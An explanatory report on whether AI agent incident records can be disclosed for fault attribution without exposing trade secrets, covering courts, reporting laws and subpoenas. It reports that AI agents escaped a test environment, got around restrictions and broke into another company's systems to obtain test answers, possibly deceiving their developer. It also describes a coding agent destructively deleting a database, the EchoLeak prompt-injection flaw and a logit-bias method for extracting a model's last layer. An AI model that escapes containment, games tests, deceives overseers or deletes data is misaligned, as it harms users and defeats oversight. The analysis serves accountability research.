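# Can incident evidence from AI agents be separated from trade-secret model internals?

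## What is the claim, and which records and secrets does it cover?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions through other software, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or placing orders, often with little supervision. An incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an agent causes harm, directly or indirectly. Working out which party or component failed, called fault attribution, requires records of what the agent received and did. The agent's developer holds many of those records and may refuse to hand them over, claiming that they contain trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because others do not generally know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Whether the refusal is sound depends on which records and secrets the developer means.

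### A deleted database

In an invented case, a small online bookshop subscribes to a coding agent, and an employee asks it to remove old test data. The agent finds two databases with similar names and runs a command that deletes the wrong one, which held eighteen months of customer orders. The command also deletes the only backup, which was in the same account.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published description of how its models should behave, gives an example of this kind of mistake, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and loses every file. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a real agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the computer became unusable.

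*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides names for the four parties involved in the bookshop's loss. The developer trained the model inside the agent. The deployer, here a separate software firm, operates the agent and serves it to customers. The bookshop is the user. The company that hosts the database is a tool provider, because the agent acted through its service. One company often fills two of these roles.

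The bookshop wants to know what the agent deleted, whether anyone can restore it, and whether the agent asked for approval first. The database host only has to show that the command arrived under valid credentials and that its system carried it out correctly. The deployer worries that its software mislabelled the two databases or skipped a confirmation step. The developer wants to know whether the model received a clear label and a clear rule and deleted the orders anyway, and whether a recent update made this more likely. An insurer or a judge starts with no records and needs enough from all of them to choose between these explanations.

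Nobody sees the whole event by default. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. The deployer can in principle see the inputs too, but may choose not to store them to protect users' privacy. The bookshop could therefore establish from the host's log that the deletion happened, without asking the developer, but the reason for it is harder to get.

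### The parts of an agent and the layers of record

An agent is built around a model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) determine how it responds to an input. The scaffold, also called a harness, is ordinary software that assembles the model's inputs, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or deployer, which the model receives before the user's request. A tool call is a request for an action by outside software, together with the request's inputs and result. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A trace is the time-ordered record of one run, including the inputs, tool calls, results, approvals and, if someone kept it, the reasoning.

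A request for "the records" could reach any of six layers.

| Layer | In the bookshop case | Who usually holds it | What a rival might hope to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and their effects | The delete command, its time, the database's reply, the missing orders | Database host, deployer, often the bookshop | Little that a paying customer cannot see |
| Inputs and permissions | The employee's request, the files the agent read, its credentials and approvals | Bookshop and deployer | Little about the model, a good deal about the bookshop |
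| System prompt and scaffold | The rule on destructive commands, the code that should have asked for confirmation | Deployer, or a developer that runs its own agent | How the product steers and checks the model |
| Chain of thought | The passage in which the model took one database for the other | Developer | Worked reasoning on which to train another model |
| Training records | The data, feedback and changes behind the latest update | Developer | Training methods and data |
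| Weights | The model itself | Developer | A working copy, given software to run it |

Model internals (weights, architecture, training data and training methods) are in the bottom two rows, but trade secrets can also include material in much higher rows. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) says that system prompts could qualify, as could knowledge of what does not work and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. The objection that disclosure would expose a company's model is therefore much narrower than the objection that it would expose its trade secrets, and support for the broader objection does not by itself establish the narrower one.

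The layers also differ in what they can be used to show. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffold), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They say that reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and log metadata such as timestamps help identify all three. User prompts and outside information help only with contextual factors, while change logs and scaffold logs help only with system factors. They list access to the model chiefly as a means of reconstructing the incident, and they propose ways to give it without handing over a copy, such as on-site access.

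Ezell and colleagues' own example shows what an outsider can't determine without the middle layers. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions and cause the assistant to reveal private data. From the public advisories, they could tell that the scaffold had failed to filter the message, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands as untrusted or had recognised them and complied. Likewise, with only the top two rows of the table, the bookshop could prove what happened and under whose permission, but not whether the scaffold or the model had confused the databases.

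Even the chain of thought might not close that gap. Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. The written record may also be getting less complete. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reports that Astra can do more of its thinking outside the written text.

A company can also fix a record's contents without showing them to anyone by sharing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and the fingerprint does not reveal the contents. If the deployer gave the bookshop a hash of its system prompt on the day of the deletion, an expert who later read the prompt in confidence could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had edited the text in between. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence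 insufficient security incident response* advises organisations to store a hashed copy, with the time, user and model, when full prompts are too sensitive to keep. That advice is risky for fault attribution, because if the company keeps only the hash, nobody can read whether the prompt forbade the deletion. Hashing also hides short or predictable text poorly, because anyone with the hash can hash a guess and compare.

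### Three versions of the claim

The objection that incident records would expose a model can mean at least three things, and different evidence would defeat each.

The strongest form of the claim is that no record good enough to explain a failure can leave out the model's internals. A single record would refute this if a competent outsider could use it to attribute the fault, and a competent rival could learn nothing from it about the internals beyond what a paying customer could learn. A paying customer is the fair comparison because anyone can buy access to a commercial agent and collect its outputs. Some versions of the bookshop's story would provide such a record. If the logs show that the agent named the right database in a warning and the employee approved the deletion anyway, much of the fault is clear without anyone looking inside the model. The harder test is an incident whose explanation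 lies in the model's behaviour.

A more modest claim is that some layers reveal methods. This seems plausible for system prompts, scaffold code and chains of thought, and is nearly true by definition for training records. It is harder to refute, because someone would have to show, for each disputed layer, that specialists who study it cannot recover any method that customers and the public lack. But it justifies withholding less. If the scaffold reveals methods, that is no reason to withhold the log of tool calls, and even within a protected layer, the part an investigator needs may be small. The bookshop's lawyer, for example, needs the rule about destructive commands but not the rest of the prompt.

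The remaining version of the claim is that one trace may be harmless but ten thousand are not, because a developer could use them for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Researchers could test this by training models on growing numbers of incident traces and comparing them with models trained on the same amount of ordinary output bought from the same company. The claim would fail if the traces gave no advantage at any number that an investigation might plausibly need. Some investigations involve many traces. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI gave the research organisations METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. If the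 claim is right, it supports limits on how many traces leave the company and who receives them, but it is a weak reason to deny the bookshop its single trace, unless thousands of such traces end up together in a public database.

### What developers have said

OpenAI gave its reasons for hiding o1's chains of thought in the model's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation of the user. It argued that this works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users unaligned text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages, and offered a model-written summary instead. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought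 models*, takes "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on reasoning it had invested in.

OpenAI's claim covers only one layer and was motivated partly by a worry about distillation. It concerned what users see in an ordinary product and did not address what investigators should see. After an incident, the monitoring argument favors giving investigators access to the reasoning, because reasoning that nobody has trained to look compliant is better evidence.

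OpenAI has kept the policy for later models. In *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers who build on GPT-5.5, OpenAI states that it does not expose the raw reasoning but offers summaries on request. Customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data can receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request, so that the model can pick up where it stopped. The encrypted reasoning could also serve as evidence, although the guide does not discuss this use. A customer who saves it has a copy that could establish what the model wrote if OpenAI later agreed, or was required, to decrypt it.

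The format of a chain of thought is not secret. OpenAI has released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and *What is reasoning* shows that the model's reasoning is ordinary text in a separate channel of the output. OpenAI does protect the content of its closed models' reasoning.

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation* (2025), a submission to a US government consultation on AI policy, Google asked the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would divulge trade secrets, let competitors duplicate products, or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. It preferred model cards and technical reports, the summaries that developers already publish. On liability, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, that deployers are often best placed to monitor and log, and that developers should not be held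 responsible for customers' misuse.

The liability argument is in tension with a narrow view of disclosure. Assigning responsibility by control requires finding out who controlled the step that failed, which is the point in dispute in the bookshop's case. The deployer's logs may settle it, but if they don't rule out the model as the cause, the next records to examine are the developer's.

In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Google claims that failure records are inseparable from model internals. Google's wording does not rule out disclosures that reveal no trade secret, and OpenAI discusses only raw reasoning. The claim is still worth testing, because a company that answers every request with a general appeal to trade secrecy in effect treats the two as inseparable without having to defend that claim.

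Debates on incident-reporting bills are limited evidence of companies' positions on traces, because a company can support such a bill without conceding anything about them. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the developer Anthropic supported the bill, two trade groups opposed it, and three more opposed it unless amended. But the reporting form has to contain only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, likewise find that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

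In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that sweeping requirements for an incident database would burden companies and collect unnecessary information. His objection does not concern trade secrets, but a proposed federal liability law that Hattingh describes does address them. It would protect developers from some claims in exchange for public disclosure, and would let them redact trade secrets only where these are "unrelated to the safety" of the product. A deployer or developer could hardly redact the rule on destructive commands under that wording.

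### The demand for complete traces

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has put the opposing case most plainly. His company hosts AI models and datasets, and it was the target of the July 2026 intrusion. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he wrote on X on 25 July that he had met OpenAI executives and asked for several remedies. He wanted complete traces of the models' activity, including the steps they took and the systems they accessed, so that researchers could study the behaviour without relying on a company's summary, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also asked for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. By late August he wanted the law to require AI companies to publish traces showing what engineers asked and what the agents did, according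 to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Others asked for similar things. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who called for "far more details", and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at a rival company, who wanted a detailed transcript. He asked, among other things, whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking and how it rationalised its behaviour. A log of commands would not show this, so his request extends to the chain of thought. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after completing its review. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) distinguishes such a report from the traces because the report explains what the company believes happened.

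The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Delangue's formula covers actions and inputs, and a complete trace would add whatever reasoning OpenAI had kept. None of these requests was for weights or training data. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the middle of the six layers in the table, and about who should see the record. Delangue wants publication, which would let every competitor read it. A judge's expert or an independent investigator could read the same trace without exposing it to competitors, so an argument against publishing it is not enough to justify withholding it from them.

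### Privacy, security and legal exposure

Companies have other reasons to withhold records, which the phrase "trade secrets" can obscure. California's law lists some of them separately. Under the enacted text on Counsel Stack, the state's own incident reports must omit information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Ezell and colleagues similarly list privacy and uncertainty about liability as obstacles distinct from access to proprietary systems.

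Privacy protects the people in the records, whatever the developer thinks, and the bookshop's trace may contain customers' names and addresses. Redacting those details usually resolves the concern, and the bookshop already has them. The greater danger is that privacy rules lead a company to erase the evidence. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. If the bookshop had signed one and kept no log of its own, much of the trace might not exist.

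Security concerns the harm that a reader could do with the record. A trace can contain working passwords or the steps of an attack on a flaw that nobody has fixed. The remedy is often to delay disclosure, since a password stops working once its owner changes it, but a general method for defeating a model's safeguards may stay dangerous for longer. Google's warning about a roadmap for adversaries is a security concern, even though Google mentions trade secrets in the same sentence.

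Legal exposure is the least creditable of the three motives and perhaps the strongest. The more clearly a record proves a party's fault, the more reason that party has to withhold it. OpenAI faced this pressure after the July incident. The Next Web reports that 15 states told it to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general then sent a subpoena. Hattingh warns that companies may redact information because they can argue that it is a trade secret, when their real reasons are less valid, and that without a way to test such claims, the law treats them as correct.

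A rough way to tell the motives apart is to change the terms of disclosure and see whether the developer still objects. Suppose the bookshop asks that a single independent expert read the system prompt and the chain of thought, under an enforceable promise not to show them to any competitor. A developer worried about rivals should find this much easier to accept than publication, although it may still doubt that the promise will hold. If it is worried about the customers' names, redaction should be enough. Neither concession helps a developer that fears being blamed, because the expert would still report who was at fault.

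## When may a company withhold incident records as trade secrets?

Suppose the bookshop sues and the developer replies that its records are trade secrets. The judge has to decide whether they are, and then how to protect them. Proving that they are trade secrets would not let the developer withhold them, because courts regularly order companies to hand over trade secrets under conditions that limit who reads them.

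### The legal definition

The U.S. Code (2021) definition of a trade secret covers all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including methods, codes and compilations. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret*, specifies that these others are people who could obtain economic value from disclosing or using the information. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court when someone steals or misuses information that fits the definition.

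European law is similar. Under *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. The other two requirements, according to a summary of the directive by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, are that the information has commercial value because it is secret and that the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

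Both systems permit some ways of discovering a secret. WIPO notes that the directive allows independent discovery and the observation, study or testing of a publicly available product. US law similarly permits reverse engineering. A rival that buys access to an agent and learns how it behaves by testing it has therefore usually not misappropriated a trade secret, although a valid contract may restrict such testing. This is another reason to compare an incident record with what a paying customer could learn.

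No office examines or registers trade secrets. A company applies the label itself, and often nobody tests it until there is a dispute.

### Which of an agent's records qualify?

The developer has a weak claim that a log of tool calls is its trade secret, because the database host and the bookshop already hold much of the information. The log may still contain a trade secret, since a list of customers and their orders is a classic example, but that secret belongs to the bookshop.

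Companies have a stronger trade-secret claim over large collections of logs. The US definition includes compilations, and the EU directive protects information that is secret in its "precise configuration and assembly". A developer could therefore claim a collection of a hundred thousand traces even if each trace would reveal nothing alone. Its claim to secrecy is also stronger when it runs the agent internally, because outsiders then see only the requests that reach their own systems. It would still have to show that the logs have economic value to someone else.

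A system prompt can qualify as a trade secret if its author protects its secrecy. The author is often the deployer, in which case the secret belongs to the deployer and the developer cannot claim it. A deployer that wants to prove its rule on destructive commands was clear can produce the prompt. Prompts also lose protection once they become generally known. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its consumer chat products, and users have gotten models to reveal many others. It is unsettled whether extracting a prompt this way counts as lawful testing when the terms of service forbid it.

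A company has a stronger claim to secrecy for the chain of thought. OpenAI hides or encrypts it, which is good evidence of reasonable measures to keep it secret. Economic value is harder to show for a single record, such as the passage in which the model mistook one database for the other, than for a large collection. Ownership is also debatable, because the model wrote the passage while working on the customer's data. The contract between the two companies may determine who owns it.

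Training records and weights fit the definition easily, provided that the developer has not published them.

On the usual reading, a record is a trade secret only if its value comes from keeping useful information from people who could exploit it, typically competitors, so embarrassment and the cost of losing a lawsuit are not enough. A developer should have trouble showing that a record is a trade secret if it would help the bookshop's lawyer but be useless to a rival developer.

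### Protective orders and sealed filings

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Demands must be proportionate to the case and cannot cover privileged material, such as a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer. But trade secrets have no absolute privilege under federal law, as the Supreme Court observed in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979).

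A company that fears disclosure can ask for a protective order. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge, for good cause, to order that a trade secret not be revealed, or be revealed only in a specified way. The company must explain what harm it expects, and a general statement that its technology is confidential is not enough. If it shows that the material is a trade secret and that disclosure could be harmful, the other side must show why it needs the material. The judge then weighs that need against the risk of harm and usually orders restricted access.

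The restrictions vary in strictness. Under a typical order, the opposing party's own staff may read ordinary confidential documents if they need to. Only outside lawyers and approved experts may read documents marked "attorneys' eyes only", and they may not show them to their client. The owner of source code often keeps it on an offline computer in a supervised room. Lawyers used the same arrangement for Toyota's engine software. An order could set similar levels of access for the bookshop's records by letting the bookshop read the log of tool calls, its lawyers read the system prompt, and one expert read the chain of thought in a supervised room.

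Developers can fairly object that an expert who has read a method cannot forget it, and that a court may never learn of a leak. Protective orders reduce the risk but do not remove it. They exclude experts who work for competitors and let the owner object to a particular person before that person sees anything. A developer can reasonably ask for tighter conditions than an ordinary order provides for a method that would be worth billions to a rival, but the passage about two similarly named databases does not need them.

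The bookshop may never read the evidence that decides its case, and hiring an expert to review it in a supervised room could cost more than the lost orders were worth. Its position is weaker if it sues only the deployer, because the developer is then an outsider to the lawsuit. Under Rule 45, a court may cancel a subpoena that would make an outsider disclose a trade secret, unless the party seeking the material shows a substantial need that it cannot otherwise meet without undue hardship. The bookshop would have to explain why the deployer's logs were not enough.

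A protective order governs what the parties exchange, but the public has a general right to read documents filed with the court, so a company that wants a filing sealed has to justify the secrecy again. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, it normally needs "compelling reasons" if the filing bears closely on the merits of the case. Trade secrets can meet that standard, and judges often seal only the sensitive passages. A judge could therefore disclose in a public judgment that the model had received a clear rule and did not follow it, while keeping the rest of the prompt sealed.

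The *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI involved far more logs. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations to see how often the system reproduced their articles. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI objected mainly on the grounds of its users' privacy. It also argued that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant, and it offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. The judges considered the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order enough to protect users' privacy.

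The order is good evidence that volume alone does not exempt logs from discovery, but it is much weaker evidence about trade secrets. This is because the conversations contained what users typed and the replies they saw, and the recipients were publishers, who do not compete with OpenAI in building models. A demand from another AI company for 20 million raw chains of thought would be a harder case.

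### Records in government hands

Developers also worry about giving traces to a regulator because anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from others. For decades, many courts treated commercial or financial information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, at least when a company had been required to provide it.

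The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through the food-stamp programme. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

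A developer that keeps its traces private and gives them to an agency that promises confidentiality would meet this test without having to prove that publication would hurt it. The ruling therefore weakens the argument that reporting to a federal regulator amounts to publishing. The drawback for the public is that an agency may be able to withhold a trace even if its release would do the developer no competitive harm. The ruling interprets only the federal act, and each state has its own public records law.

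### Disclosure in European courts

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, puts more pressure on companies to disclose their records. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make a compensation claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If that evidence contains a trade secret or alleged trade secret, the court can take specific measures to keep it confidential. The directive's preamble mentions limiting how many people may see a document and providing redacted versions.

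Under Article 10, if a defendant does not disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence, but the best evidence may be the records it withheld. The claimant must still prove the damage and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it. Even so, withholding records is no longer safe for a developer whose agent has plainly caused a loss.

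The bookshop could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it. The directive also excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so the user in OpenAI's desktop example, who lost every file, might have a claim for the family photographs but not for the work documents. Many incidents involving agents happen to businesses, which would have to rely on their contracts and national law.

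In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice addressed who judges a secrecy claim. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the firm behind the check would not properly explain it. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The Court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

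The Court also held that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not set a general rule that secrecy prevails. The ruling concerns automated decisions about individuals, so it would not directly help the bookshop. But the same procedure would suit incident records, because someone independent would read the record before anyone ruled on the secrecy claim.

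### Duties to report incidents

Reporting laws require a company to report incidents before anybody sues. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed such laws for developers of the most capable models. Arnold and Llerena found that all three define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) and for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices (Article 73).

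| Law | What triggers a report | What the report contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Four items, including the date and a short description | The state's emergency services office |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Little more than a date and summary | A state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Little more than a date and summary | The state |
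| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | An initial report if necessary, then a complete one | National market surveillance authorities |

SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from the safety documents it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports go to the state, and California exempts them from its public-records law, so the public cannot demand them. Officials may still share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. These reports contain so little that a developer would rarely have a trade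 secret to redact.

The AI Act applies a similar approach to more information. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. The article restricts what officials may do with a record but gives the provider no general right to withhold it. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, so US authorities could in principle learn about an incident from the EU.

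In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to report the incident. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident in the state laws require actual harm, beginning with bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in this case.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived their developer, since they got around their restrictions and used stolen answers. But deception is hard to define, and the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task. The evaluation was meant to test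 hacking skill in a closed environment, so any deception arguably occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophic risk condition the hardest to meet, because the financial damage was limited and the event was far from causing mass injury.

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the laws require a report only if a model deceived someone or the risk has grown. Officials often cannot tell whether either has happened until they have investigated. Arnold and Llerena would require short reports on a much wider range of events and give agencies the power to ask for details afterwards. They also want clear confidentiality rules, to reassure companies about their intellectual property.

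They want to know how the test environment was built, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how the models' safeguards differed from those of public models, when OpenAI noticed the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Staff could answer most of these questions from the scaffold, the prompts, the monitoring alerts and the company's correspondence. Answering the question about incentives may also require training records, but none of the questions requires a copy of the weights.

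European law had a different gap. The duties in Article 55 apply once a provider places a model on the market, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to an internal research model it had never released. The agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, so if OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market by then, a regulator might argue that the duties covered at least its part in the intrusion.

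The two articles take practical effect at different times, which adds some confusion. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Article 73 has little practical effect until the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply. Most of those rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them.

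### State subpoenas

State attorneys general were able to demand OpenAI's records without a reporting law. On 3 August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's, sent a letter warning that OpenAI could face sanctions in any later lawsuit if it failed to preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. On 20 August, Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said it wanted to find out whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products had broken that law.

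The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires OpenAI to produce, by 14 September, every document relating to the intrusion or the testing that led to it. OpenAI may withhold material only under a legal privilege and must list whatever it withholds. The subpoena has no separate exception for trade secrets. If a database depends on proprietary software, OpenAI must supply the keys and instructions needed to read it.

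OpenAI could still try to claim secrecy as a privilege. Alabama's rules of evidence include a qualified privilege for trade secrets, which does not apply if it would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. OpenAI could also object that the demand is too broad. The seventh request covers all materials relating to the unreleased model, which, read literally, includes its training records and perhaps its weights. An investigator who wanted to know why the agents escaped would not need most of that. OpenAI would have found it harder to resist a request for the traces, prompts and alerts.

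California's attorney general, who had opened an investigation in September, followed with a subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, has also served a subpoena, Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

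Employees can also provide records, at some risk to themselves. Duball, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had allegedly shared confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research during the review of the July incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

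US trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Private evaluators are usually neither, so the immunity usually doesn't cover disclosures to them. It also protects only against liability for the disclosure, and does not by itself protect the person from being fired. Article 5 of the European Union's trade-secrets directive is broader, because it requires courts to dismiss a claim against someone who revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, whoever received the information.

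### Bills before Congress

Several proposals in Congress would change what developers must disclose or when they can be sued. On 24 September, four senators from both parties presented a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Auditors can examine records that a company would never publish.

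Other proposals concern liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make both the developers and the operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). She released it as a discussion draft on 7 October.

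The liability proposals could affect access to records even if they never mention trade secrets. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that act against their instructions. A claimant whose case has no basis in law usually loses before discovery begins, and so before any argument over a protective order.

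## Could a rival copy a model from its incident records?

How tightly a court should restrict an incident record depends on what a competitor could do with it if it leaked. A competitor might want the model's weights, its abilities (which another model can acquire without the weights), or the methods the developer used to build and steer it. Incident records expose these to very different degrees.

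### Recovering weights from outputs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, its last layer gives every token in its vocabulary a numerical score, called a logit. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The user normally sees only that token.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this last layer from commercial OpenAI models, with the company's permission, by reconstructing the scores. Just before the last layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by W, a table of weights with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the scores. The attack relies on the vocabulary being much larger than h. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000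 tokens, so every answer contains 32,000 scores, but all possible answers lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions.

An attacker who could see all the scores would send many random prompts and put the answers in a table. If the model's width is h, the first h answers are normally linearly independent and every later answer is a linear combination of them, so counting the independent answers gives h. A standard factorisation of the table then gives W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for a transformer of the usual design, the scores alone cannot determine W exactly.

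The attackers knew of no commercial service that returned all the scores, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The attackers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five with the token that was already most likely. They then subtracted the bias and that token's log-probability from each of the other four log-probabilities, which gave the four scores relative to that token's score. They repeated this across the vocabulary to get every score for one prompt, and they needed the scores for at least h prompts.

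That took many queries but little money. Finding the width of OpenAI's small model ada (1,024) took fewer than 2 million queries and about $1, and recovering its last layer took fewer than 20 million and about $4. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, finding the width alone cost about $200. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting its last layer would take up to 400 million queries and $2,000, but they did not do it.

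The last layer is a small part of a model, with about 131 million weights (2% of the total) in LLaMA 7B and about 0.4% of the total in the 65-billion-weight version. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for recovering other layers, because the rest of the model is not linear, and no immediate practical use for the recovered layer.

An ordinary text trace has none of the information this attack needs. It contains the tokens the model chose, but no scores for the others. The prompts are whatever the incident involved, and nobody can use a finished record to repeat a query with a bias added. Carlini and colleagues also devised attacks that work without log-probabilities, but the attacker must still be able to add a bias and make about four to ten queries for each score.

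A developer's internal logs might contain scores as well as text. If they kept only the five highest log-probabilities at each step, a rival still could not carry out the attack, because every step adds h unknown numbers and only five known ones. But a rival with complete lists of scores for more than h steps could run the attack on the file, without any access to the model. Published models have widths in the thousands or low tens of thousands, so a single trace of 100,000 tokens could be enough. A developer should therefore remove complete lists of scores before handing over a trace. An investigator who wants to know how close the bookshop's agent came to asking for confirmation can request the few relevant scores.

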